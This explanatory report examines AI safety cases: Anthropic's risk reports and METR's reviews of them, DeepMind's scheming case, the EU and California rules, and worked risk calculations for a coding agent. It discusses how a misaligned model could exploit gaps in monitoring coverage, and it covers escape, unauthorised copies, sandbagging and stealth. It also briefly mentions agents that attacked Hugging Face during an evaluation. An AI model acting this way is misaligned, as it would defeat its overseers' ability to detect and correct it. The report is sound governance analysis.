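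### How the safeguards claim treats internal and external use

Anthropic divides Claim 5 by where people use the model and by whether the harm is reversible. For reversible harm from internal use, it argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors, that the monitoring would probably detect at least one, and that staff would then stop the rest.

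Repeated attempts are much more likely to be detected if each one has an independent chance of being noticed. Suppose monitoring covers 60 per cent of the places where a model might make an attempt and detects half of the attempts in those places. A single attempt then has a 30 per cent chance of detection, and ten independent attempts have a 97 per cent chance that at least one is detected. But if the model makes all ten attempts in the same place, the chance is only about 60 per cent, because monitoring may not cover that place at all. The chance would be even lower if the model knew where the gaps were and used them.

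Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately, because learning from an early attempt is no use if that attempt has already done harm that cannot be undone. It expects these threats to involve escape or an unauthorised internal copy, and argues that its safeguards would probably act before the catastrophe. It also addresses deliberate underperformance separately. It thinks this is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and believes that staff could catch it.

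Anthropic's only claim about external use is that catastrophic harm from it is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". It expects external use to be smaller in volume and more conservative. The wording implies less confidence in the safeguards for external use than for internal use, so the conclusion depends more on how customers behave. For example, if safeguards missed 10 per cent of the harm from internal use and 40 per cent of the harm from external use, external use would be less risky only if its harm before safeguards was less than a quarter of the internal figure.

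In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its alignment risk rating at low but noted that making Fable 5 generally available had opened "new pathways" to harm. The wider release created those pathways regardless of the model's disposition. Model 2 had no customers, so a claim about its external use is easy to support, but Anthropic would need new evidence if it changed its mind and released the model.

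Anthropic lists four limitations after its argument, all concerning the model: its covert capabilities may be stronger than believed, its abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, it may recognise tests more often, and its context-dependent faults may be harder to find and more harmful. None of the four headings mentions longer runs, new permissions or more users, although any of these could undermine Claim 5 even if the model did not change. Anthropic discusses the limits of its monitoring in an appendix.

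### The exclusions and the change of rating

The misalignment section leaves out honest mistakes by a model and intentional misuse by people. A separate section covers misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but neither would cover a customer who used a model for fraud or an agent that deleted a hospital's records because it misread an instruction.

The equivalent section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* was called "Sabotage", and its definition included a model that inadvertently altered the results of safety research. Anthropic named "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" as one possible cause. By April, Anthropic had excluded both mistakes and misuse from its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The August definition no longer mentions inadvertent harm.

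The best-known change in the August report is the rise in the rating from "very low" to "low", but the two ratings don't cover quite the same thing because the August report uses a narrower definition. That should have reduced the assessed risk, if it changed anything, so the rise probably reflects a real loss of confidence. SC Media attributes the rise to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

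Readers can't check the ratings by calculation, because words like "low" have no probabilities attached. In February Anthropic described the size of harm it had in mind as an increase of 50 per cent or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. This partly defines the severity of the harm but not its probability, so a company and its critics could agree on every fact in the report and still disagree about whether the risk was "low".

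The February report also gives an unusual account of what "safe enough" means. Anthropic assessed how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and, separately, how much risk there would be if the whole industry had models and practices like its own. It concluded that its continued development and deployment passed a societal cost-benefit test. Such a test allows a higher risk if the benefits are large, whereas Buhl and colleagues illustrated their objective with a fixed ceiling on risk. A safety case could use either, but the cost-benefit test also requires a reviewer to examine the benefits, which may go to people other than those who bear the risk.

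### How the earlier reports stated their scope

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, was a practice exercise. It assessed the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 and concluded that the sabotage risk was very low but not fully negligible. The evidence mostly covers the period up to 20 August, and the report came out on 28 October.

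The pilot set out conditions under which its conclusion would extend to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Buhl and colleagues had recommended this sort of allowance a year earlier. As soon as a new model is ready, staff can use the conditions to determine whether the existing case covers it or they have to write more.

In February 2026 Anthropic switched to assessing the whole company, covering every model, even those it ran only internally, and planned a new report every three to six months. This keeps a dangerous internal model from being overlooked because it hasn't been released. However, a report fixed to a date provides less information about later models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 soon after the August report's coverage ended, so readers had to use the system card for an assessment of it.

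Anthropic described the effect of autonomy most directly in February, using two illustrative cases. If models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work and people reviewed what the models did, Anthropic would consider sabotage with catastrophic effects very unlikely. If organisations routinely gave models significant technical work with "very little human oversight", as they would a senior employee, Anthropic would consider such sabotage "highly plausible". The likelihood would then also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

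These cases come close to showing where the February conclusion would stop holding. But Anthropic gave no measure that a reviewer could use to judge how far its actual use had moved from one towards the other, such as the share of code that nobody reads or the longest run without a check. Its four numbered claims in that report were about the model: what to expect from earlier models, what the alignment assessment found, whether the model could have undermined that assessment, and how limited its hidden reasoning and independent work were. The report covered safeguards in a separate part. By August they had become claims in the main argument, which is an improvement because a reviewer can now see where the conclusion depends on them.

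### What METR's reviewers saw and concluded

METR has reviewed these reports since the pilot, with very different amounts of access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, and asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. METR agreed with the report's risk assessment.

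The next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received an unredacted copy, and examined first the version of 11 February and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers found the evidence clearly presented in general but wanted more analysis in some places. METR published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. This is useful because an argument that improves under review would otherwise look as if it had been sound from the start.

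In May, METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's company-wide report from February. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were by then too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. This was a judgment of the argument, and a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. But 16 colleagues who talk to one another and use the same tools provide fewer than 16 independent opinions.

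METR reviewed two sections of the August report under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither, and its feedback changed none of the conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says in summary that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

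Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't tell whether a safeguard it describes, such as internal monitoring, was ever switched on. When Anthropic wrote its February report, it didn't know that its biological-weapons classifiers were missing, so reviewers couldn't have learned this from the report.

METR had much better access for its November review of the section on automated research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR received internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and suspected that AI assistance explained much of the change. It warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work that a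 computer can't grade.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research in the August report, and its policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress before AI assistance. METR's range for the acceleration, about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, extends both below and above a doubling.

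Readers outside METR and Anthropic can't fully check this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as acknowledging that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR had the right to disclose that such redactions had been made, so readers at least know that part of the argument is missing.

METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after the coverage date, and its review of automated research 113 days after it. If capabilities are improving at twice the old rate, the same delay leaves a review twice as far behind current capabilities. The company needs to know whether the model it is using in November is safe enough, but reviewers can only confirm that for the model it had in July.

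METR has also tried assessing risk without starting from a developer's own argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally during one month. A common assessment makes the companies easier to compare, but the report's scope is narrow, and it wasn't meant to support any conclusion about customers.

### Narrower cases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

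OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. They may also leave a gap before deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, which a safety case for reinforcement learning would not necessarily cover.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's published case has a wide conclusion and a limited argument. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company proposed tests of two abilities that they consider necessary for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that the developer doesn't share. The two abilities are stealth, which means getting around oversight, and situational awareness, which means reasoning about the model's own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming in real deployment.

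Outside reviewers of the case found that its top claim was very broad compared with the argument supporting it. A reader may take the claim to hold for any tools, run length or number of copies, but the evidence comes from particular tests under particular conditions. The developer could fix this by collecting broader evidence or by narrowing the claim. Narrowing it would take much less work, and the case would still be useful for the deployments it covered.

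### What the rules require

The EU's rules require the most information about deployment. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model it puts on the market.

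In that report, the company must describe the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. It must explain how people use the model or will probably use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also list the versions in use and explain how their safeguards differ. Finally, it must justify accepting the risk and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which are in effect the limits of the safety case.

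The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools, the ease of running many copies, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems. These closely match the factors in the formula. The Code sets no maximum for any of them, so the company has to decide what is acceptable and defend its decision.

A signatory must update its report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. If a deliberate change requires an update, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. If its model were large enough for the Code to apply, the software company in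 the earlier example would have to reassess the risk before releasing its agent with a password for live systems. However, the duty to submit a report depends on whether the model is on the EU market, so a model that a company keeps only for its own work, as Anthropic did with Model 2, may not need one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more explicitly. Most of its duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how the developer manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

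When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It does not have to publish these summaries. It reviews its public framework at least once a year.

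SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it covers only certain ways a model could cause that harm. Most of the incidents in the previous sections fall far below these thresholds. The law also lets developers decide how strict their frameworks should be. A company that promises to "manage" the risk from internal use can hardly ever be shown to have failed, unlike one that promises to stop an agent within ten minutes.

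The policy advocate Nathan Calvin made a similar criticism of Anthropic, which had written a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin called this framework weaker and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when a fixed rule may be out of date within months, but it removes the main benefit of a published limit, which is that outsiders can tell when the company has exceeded it. OpenAI's May 2026 framework likewise covers internal use only in some cases.

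The table compares Anthropic's two company-wide reports with the two sets of rules. "Argued" means Anthropic supports the point in words without setting a measurable limit. The entries for the rules show what a developer must describe or assess.

| Factor | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Bounded: all the company's models at the time | Bounded: models as of 15 July | Each version on the market | Each new or substantially modified model at release |
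| Chance of a harmful failure | Argued from alignment evidence | Argued in Claims 1 to 4 | Must assess and justify | Must assess for catastrophic risk |
| Unsupervised work | Argued through two illustrative cases | No claim of its own | Must consider the level of oversight | No limit on running time |
| Tools and permissions | Argued pathway by pathway | Argued pathway by pathway | Must describe; new tools can require an update | Must publish general restrictions on use |
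| Number of tasks and users | Described, with no limit | Argued for external use only | Must consider | Omitted |
| Safeguards | Argued separately from the main claims | Argued in Claims 5 and 6 | Must describe for each version | Must describe in the framework |
| Internal use | Argued | Argued in most detail | Must describe for models on the market | Must assess and report to the state |
| Honest mistakes | Included where the stakes are very high | Omitted | Only if they create systemic risk | Omitted below the threshold for catastrophe |

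## What a complete safety case must bound, with a worked example

Neither Anthropic's reports nor the current rules set a maximum run length or number of tasks. A developer has to choose these limits itself and state them so that someone else can check whether it has exceeded them. The table gives ten bounds that the company might write for a small pilot of the coding agent from the first section.

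| Bound | Example for the pilot | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms considered | Damage to the company's systems or its customers through mistakes, misalignment or manipulated inputs; excludes sabotage by an engineer | A hazard analysis by people who know the systems, with a reason for each exclusion |
| Model version | One version, with its instructions, memory and tools | Alignment tests and audits of that exact combination |
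| Users | 50 trained engineers | Access records; a trial with typical users |
| Run length | 500 actions or one hour, whichever comes first | Tests at least as long; software that enforces the limit |
| Permissions | Read and change a copy of the code | Attempts to reach anything else from the agent's own account |
| Volume and simultaneous copies | 10,000 tasks a month; 20 copies at once | An enforced quota; tests with 20 copies running together |
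| Environment | An isolated machine with no internet | A connection test before each run; attacks by a red team |
| Safeguard coverage and response time | Monitoring of every run; a stop within 10 minutes of a harmful action | Planted failures, timed from the action to the stop |
| Total residual risk | Expected loss of $100 a month; no single loss above $50,000 | A calculation from the other bounds; a named person who accepts the result |
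| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if a listed change occurs | Dated evidence and a record of changes |

Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming left some of these entries blank. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, but it had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply a definition. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and surrounding software. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Gmail and Android.

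The reviewers also asked how long the case would hold. A model that understands its own situation is more useful, so DeepMind would be working to increase an ability whose absence the case relied on. An expiry date isn't enough for a claim like that. The developer also has to say which test result would end it early. (The reviewers held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, though they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one.)

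OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts comes with a second checkable bound. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), if an alert suggests a serious security violation, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI later extended it to all use of Astra with tools. The two periods don't limit misbehaviour to an hour, because the first period starts only when the monitoring detects something.

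### One agent at three stages

Suppose the company has good evidence that its agent fails harmfully on at most one in 10,000 tasks, and that a failure nobody stops costs $1,000 on average. The company runs a pilot, then gives the agent to all its staff, then sells it to the public. The model and the alignment evidence stay the same. The formula from the first section gives these monthly losses.

| Stage | Tasks | Harmful failures | Share stopped | Unstopped failures | Expected loss |
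|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10,000 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 | $100 |
| Company-wide | 1 million | 100 | 90% | 10 | $10,000 |
| Public | 100 million | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | $5 million |

The expected loss grows 50,000-fold. Volume accounts for a factor of 10,000, and the remaining factor of five comes from weaker safeguards, since the company can't watch its customers' systems as closely as its own.

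Now the company lets the agent put changes straight into live systems, so one unstopped failure in 1,000 costs $10 million. Of the 5,000 unstopped failures a month at the public stage, five are of this kind and cost $50 million in total. The other 4,995 cost almost $5 million, which brings the monthly total to about $55 million. In the pilot, the same permission would have raised the expected loss from $100 to about $1,100, an increase that a manager might approve without much thought. If nobody reviewed the permission before the public release, it would cost the company about $50 million a month.

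To get back to the pilot's $100 a month by changing a single bound at the public stage, the company would need one of the following.

| Bound changed | Without the permission | With the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| Share of failures stopped | 99.999% | 99.99991% |
| Average loss per unstopped failure | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Volume | 2,000 tasks a month | About 180 tasks a month |

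Better alignment alone won't be enough, since supporting even a failure rate of one in 500 million would take 1.5 billion tests without a failure. Cutting the volume works, but the public product would then handle fewer tasks than the pilot. Combining measures is more reasonable. If the company stopped 99.9 per cent of failures and held the average loss to $10, it could run all 100 million tasks with an expected loss of $100 a month.

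Withholding the permission is the most effective single step, because it removes $50 million of the $55 million. If customers need the permission, the company could do nearly as well by releasing each change to a few machines first, which would cap the cost of any failure at $10,000. The five large failures would then cost at most $50,000 a month in total, and the company wouldn't have to learn anything new about the model's character.

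A public product may not need to match the pilot's total. The pilot cost one cent per task, and the public version costs five cents, or 55 with the new permission. If the company withheld the permission and again stopped 90 per cent of failures, the cost would return to one cent per task, or $1 million a month. That may be acceptable for 100 million useful tasks. But comparing costs per task makes no sense for a catastrophe, because people care about the chance that it happens at all.

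The later stages also call for stronger evidence. Barrett and colleagues use a scheme from the car industry that sets the required rigour by severity, exposure and controllability. These correspond roughly to the loss per failure, the volume and the share of failures stopped. An argument that was good enough for deployment to 50 engineers may therefore be too weak for deployment to the public, even if every statement in it is still true.

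### What the average leaves out

With the new permission, the company-wide stage has an expected loss of about $110,000 a month. The company will lose roughly $10,000 in 99 months out of 100 and at least $10 million in the other. The chance of at least one such large loss in a year is about 11 per cent. A firm with $3 million in the bank could easily afford the average loss and still be bankrupted by one bad month. Correlated failures add to this danger.

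The average doesn't work for the worst harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero, however negligible, would then give an infinite expected loss, and the calculation couldn't distinguish a careful deployment from a reckless one. They suggest using the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The person responsible keeps reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

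That helps with ordinary hazards, but it doesn't solve the problem of infinite harm. If the harm is unlimited, no cost of preventing it is disproportionate, so nobody could ever deploy under the principle. A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the ceiling.

Another weakness is that the estimate looks more precise than it is. The failure rate of one in 10,000 is an upper bound, and the true rate might be one in a million. If between 50 and 90 per cent of failures are stopped, and the average loss is between $100 and $10,000, the expected public loss is between $1,000 and $50 million a month. Even that range holds only if an agent tested on the company's own code does no worse on other people's code. The formula also includes only harms that somebody has thought of.

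Safety engineers deal with this partly by relying less on estimates. In a worst-case argument, they assume that the agent always does the most damaging thing its permissions allow, and they calculate the loss. If the isolated machine holds only copies, and replacing all the lost work would cost $50,000, then the worst-case loss is $50,000 however well aligned the agent is. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that the machine is isolated, so the developer still needs alignment evidence in case the isolation fails.

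Engineers also state their confidence, but "confidence" has two meanings. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, distinguishes how hard the tests would have been for an unreliable system to pass from the probability that the system is reliable. Anyone deciding whether to deploy wants that probability, but the 3/n bound gives only the first kind of confidence.

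Suppose the agent is either perfect or fails in one task out of 10,000, and it completes 30,000 tests without a failure. A faulty agent would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. A reader who thought beforehand that the two possibilities were equally likely can now be 95 per cent sure that the agent is perfect. One who thought there was a 90 per cent chance of the fault can be only 69 per cent sure. A developer who writes "95 per cent confidence" in a safety case should therefore say whether it means that a faulty agent would have failed at least one test 95 per cent of the time, or that the agent is 95 per cent likely to be perfect. If it means the second, it should also say how likely it thought the fault was before the tests.

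### Whether to use numbers at all

Many people who work on AI safety cases doubt that such estimates can be trusted much. Feakins and colleagues note that most existing analyses are qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods from other industries to struggle with frontier models. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and, as The Indian Express reports, acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings new complexity. The worry is that a figure like $5 million looks like a measurement, so managers may stop asking where it came from. Staff who want to release the product can also adjust an assumption until the figure is low enough.

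A judgment in words still depends on the same quantities, but it makes them harder to question. Suppose the company calls the public risk "low" and, if pressed, would tolerate a loss of $100,000 a month. At 100 million tasks a month and $1,000 per failure, it is assuming that at most one task in a million ends in an unstopped failure. Its evidence supports a limit of only one in 20,000, which is fifty times too high, and a reader who saw only the word "low" could not tell.

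Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for listing unresolved defeaters without quantifying the resulting risk or explaining why it was acceptable. But when they weighed DeepMind's test results, they used labels such as "moderate confirmation" and "weak confirmation" instead of point estimates, because any figures would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the real disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful.

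Their caution seems right for the question of whether a test of stealth predicts stealth in real use, which can't be answered by multiplying numbers together. But staff can count the tasks, the money allowed under a spending cap, and the minutes between an alert and a stop. A developer can combine those figures with a range for the failure rate and see which assumption the decision depends on most.

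Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose such a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They consider a limit on risk more principled than a limit on capability but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies define an acceptable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. The same approach works for deployment. If the company will tolerate $100,000 a month under the public conditions, it can work back to a limit of 2 million tasks, which is easy to check. Any error in the original estimate carries over to the limit, so the safety case should include the derivation so that a reviewer can redo it.

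A developer can also allow for uncertainty without quantifying it. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Buhl and colleagues explain that other industries commonly divide risk into three regions. Nobody may operate a system whose risk is above an upper limit, and a system whose risk is below a lower limit needs no further safeguards. Between the two limits, the operator must take every reasonable measure to reduce the risk, as the ALARP principle requires. Regulators typically set the objectives. If a developer sets its own, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess those objectives as well as the argument.

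AI developers mostly set their own risk limits at present. According to OpenAI's November account, its own Safety Advisory Group may review decisions on whether a model can move to its next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Developers also don't share a definition of severe harm. OpenAI's framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. DeepMind has said that society should decide what counts as severe. Barrett and colleagues respond that until society does, DeepMind has to say what its case covers. For their review, they used more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. An accident that killed 60 people would be severe under OpenAI's definition but not necessarily under the reviewers'. None of these definitions limits how likely such an event may be.

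Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the level, and the three-stage example suggests why. In the pilot, the company bears nearly all of the $100 loss and is entitled to take that risk. At the public stage, most of the $5 million loss falls on customers, who can refuse the product if the company tells them the risk. Some of it falls on people who have never heard of the agent, and the company has no authority to accept that risk for them.

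Regulators can decide how much harm to the public is tolerable without knowing how a model works, and the developer can still be responsible for showing that its model meets the limit. Regulators do know less about the models than developers do, and they can be slow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* mentions an alternative, a joint standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027. It could at least give the companies common definitions and make it harder for one of them to choose the most lenient. But a strict limit would still burden all three, and the public would have no seat on the body.

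### Hazards that nobody listed

A safety case based on a list of hazards is only as complete as the list, and critics object that no list can be complete for a general-purpose system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the major risks of such systems as hard to anticipate fully or constrain in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. It also notes that they have little guidance on where one system ends and another begins when several suppliers provide the parts.

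Barrett and colleagues found such a gap in DeepMind's reasoning. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers cited two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both required only privileged access to important systems and a failure of the usual checks. Because these were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model would succeed, but they undermine DeepMind's assumption about people.

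Hard limits partly answer the objection, because a cap on payments also limits the damage from faults that nobody has imagined. An automatic limit on Knight Capital's total orders would have reduced its loss even if no one had foreseen that particular error.

This answer works for money, machines and stored data, which a company can count and restrict, but not for information. If a model's explanation helps somebody build a weapon, the developer has no resource to cap and must rely on having anticipated that use. The objection therefore seems correct against any claim that a general-purpose model is safe whatever people do with it. It is much weaker against a claim about one agent with fixed permissions, because the developer can inspect everything the agent can reach.

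The list also has to stay open to additions. Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the actions meant to reduce it. It helps if someone other than the author of the safety case maintains the log. Feakins and colleagues cite an objection by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The objection has some merit, since a person whose job is to argue that a system is safe has little reason to look for more hazards. Barrett's team tried to correct for this by starting from the assumption that the system was unsafe and writing three counter-cases against deployment. But their review took about four person-months, and OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready for testing within one month.

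### Which changes reopen the case

The bounds become useful in daily work when each has a rule for responding to changes. The company can review the changes it decides to make before making them. For changes it didn't choose, staff have to reduce the agent's access before they know what went wrong.

| Change | What the company does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or credential | Reviews it before granting it | The agent may reach more than the tool's name suggests |
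| Longer runs | Tests runs of the new length first | The known failure rate applies to shorter runs |
| Tenfold volume | Reviews the case before reaching it | Failures and alerts grow tenfold, but the staff may not |
| New model version | Repeats the alignment tests and the search for what it can reach | A newer version can behave worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra did |
| Loss of monitoring | Stops new tasks at once | Nobody knows what share of failures the company is stopping |
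| Incident or near miss | Pauses the affected use and finds every claim that relied on the failed assumption | Repairing one weakness doesn't show that the rest of the barrier holds |

A company can easily get around rules like these by accident. Suppose the volume triples, the runs become three times as long, and the share of failures stopped falls from 90 to 80 per cent. If the failure rate per task rises in proportion to the length of the run, the expected loss is now about 18 times its old value, yet no single change was large enough to trigger the tenfold rule. The company should recalculate the expected loss after every change and reopen the case when it passes a set multiple of its value in the last approved case. It should compare every other figure with that case too, because if it compares only with last month, four doublings in a row will take it to 16 times the approved volume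 without a review.

OpenAI's framework adopts the EU's duty to update reports. At its six-monthly check, the company considers no update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Capabilities never change in the three-stage example, so the company could decide that no update was needed while the expected loss grew 50,000-fold. A separate trigger, for uses that materially increase the risk, ought to catch this growth, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for "materially".

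A company can update some claims continuously, without waiting for a review. Researchers call this dynamic assurance, and they call a safety case updated this way a dynamic safety case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) works through the example of a system that has to switch off its machine-learned perception on demand. Tests before deployment give a first estimate of how reliably it does so. In operation, engineers count the successes and failures, use Bayes' rule to revise the estimate, and enter the new figure in the model of overall risk.

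For the coding agent, suppose the company's evidence that its safeguards stop 90 per cent of harmful failures is equivalent to observing about 100 failures, 90 of them stopped. In the first weeks of company-wide use, staff find 40 more harmful failures, of which the safeguards stopped 30. The combined total is 120 stopped out of 140, or 86 per cent. This drop of about four percentage points raises the unstopped share from 10 to just over 14 per cent, so the expected loss is 43 per cent higher. If the company had set 88 per cent as the lowest acceptable figure, it would reopen the safety case immediately.

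The 40 failures include only those that someone noticed, so the true share stopped is probably lower. The company needs to audit a random sample of ordinary runs to find out by how much. Updating also changes only the figures already in the model. It can show that a known safeguard is getting worse, but a person has to rewrite the argument to cover a new kind of failure.

### How much clean use can justify

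Developers often expand deployment in stages and treat a period without failures as permission to start the next stage. The small first stage is valuable in itself, as OpenAI found with its long-horizon model, but it is harder to decide how large the next stage can be.

Bishop and colleagues have worked on this for self-driving cars, using a method called "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises it. The developer starts with a small deployment to limit the early risk. It then uses the operating record so far to calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting through a fixed future period without a failure, which governs the next stage. The bound rises as safe operation continues.

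The answer depends heavily on what the developer believed at the start. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 tasks without a harmful failure, and the developer wants to know the chance that the next 100,000 will also be clean. If it initially treated every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the chance is 10,001/110,001, or about 9 per cent. If it was instead 80 per cent sure at the start that the agent never fails, and treated all other rates as equally likely, the same record gives a chance of over 99.99 per cent. The second result is so high almost entirely because of the initial 80 per cent, so a reviewer should ask about that figure.

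Conservative Bayesian methods, which the self-driving research uses, make this dependence visible. The assessor states only a belief they have grounds for, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The calculation then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief.

More failure-free use eventually stops adding confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70 per cent confident has no faults. If the assessor also doubts that the tests are independent, confidence levels off below certainty however many tests the system passes. In a simplified version, there is a 25 per cent chance of a fault that the tests would eventually reveal, and a 5 per cent chance of one that they would all miss for the same reason. Passing endless tests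 would rule out only the first kind, so confidence that the system has no faults can never exceed 0.70/0.75, or about 93 per cent. An agent that recognises tests, or that has a trigger absent from the pilot, has a fault of the second kind. To exceed that limit, the company needs a different kind of evidence.

Moving to a new setting further weakens the record as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's clean record in one setting should raise confidence in the car in another. The assessor starts 80 per cent confident in the car, which then handles 200 scenarios in the new setting without a failure. Those scenarios alone raise confidence to 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9 per cent, with diminishing gains from any more.

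That example is also favourable because the car moves to an easier setting, where adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of the total, down from 14 per cent. The assessor therefore has some reason to think it will do no worse. AI developers usually move the other way, from trained staff using an isolated machine to strangers using live systems. They can't assume the new setting is no harder, and without that assumption the old record supports a much weaker claim.

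Suppose the company wants the public version to have the same expected loss as company-wide use, $10,000 a month, without the dangerous permission. If it relies on alignment alone, the failure rate has to be below one in 5 million, which takes 15 million tasks without a harmful failure to support. At a million tasks a month, the company-wide stage would have to run for 15 months, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model, which would mean starting again.

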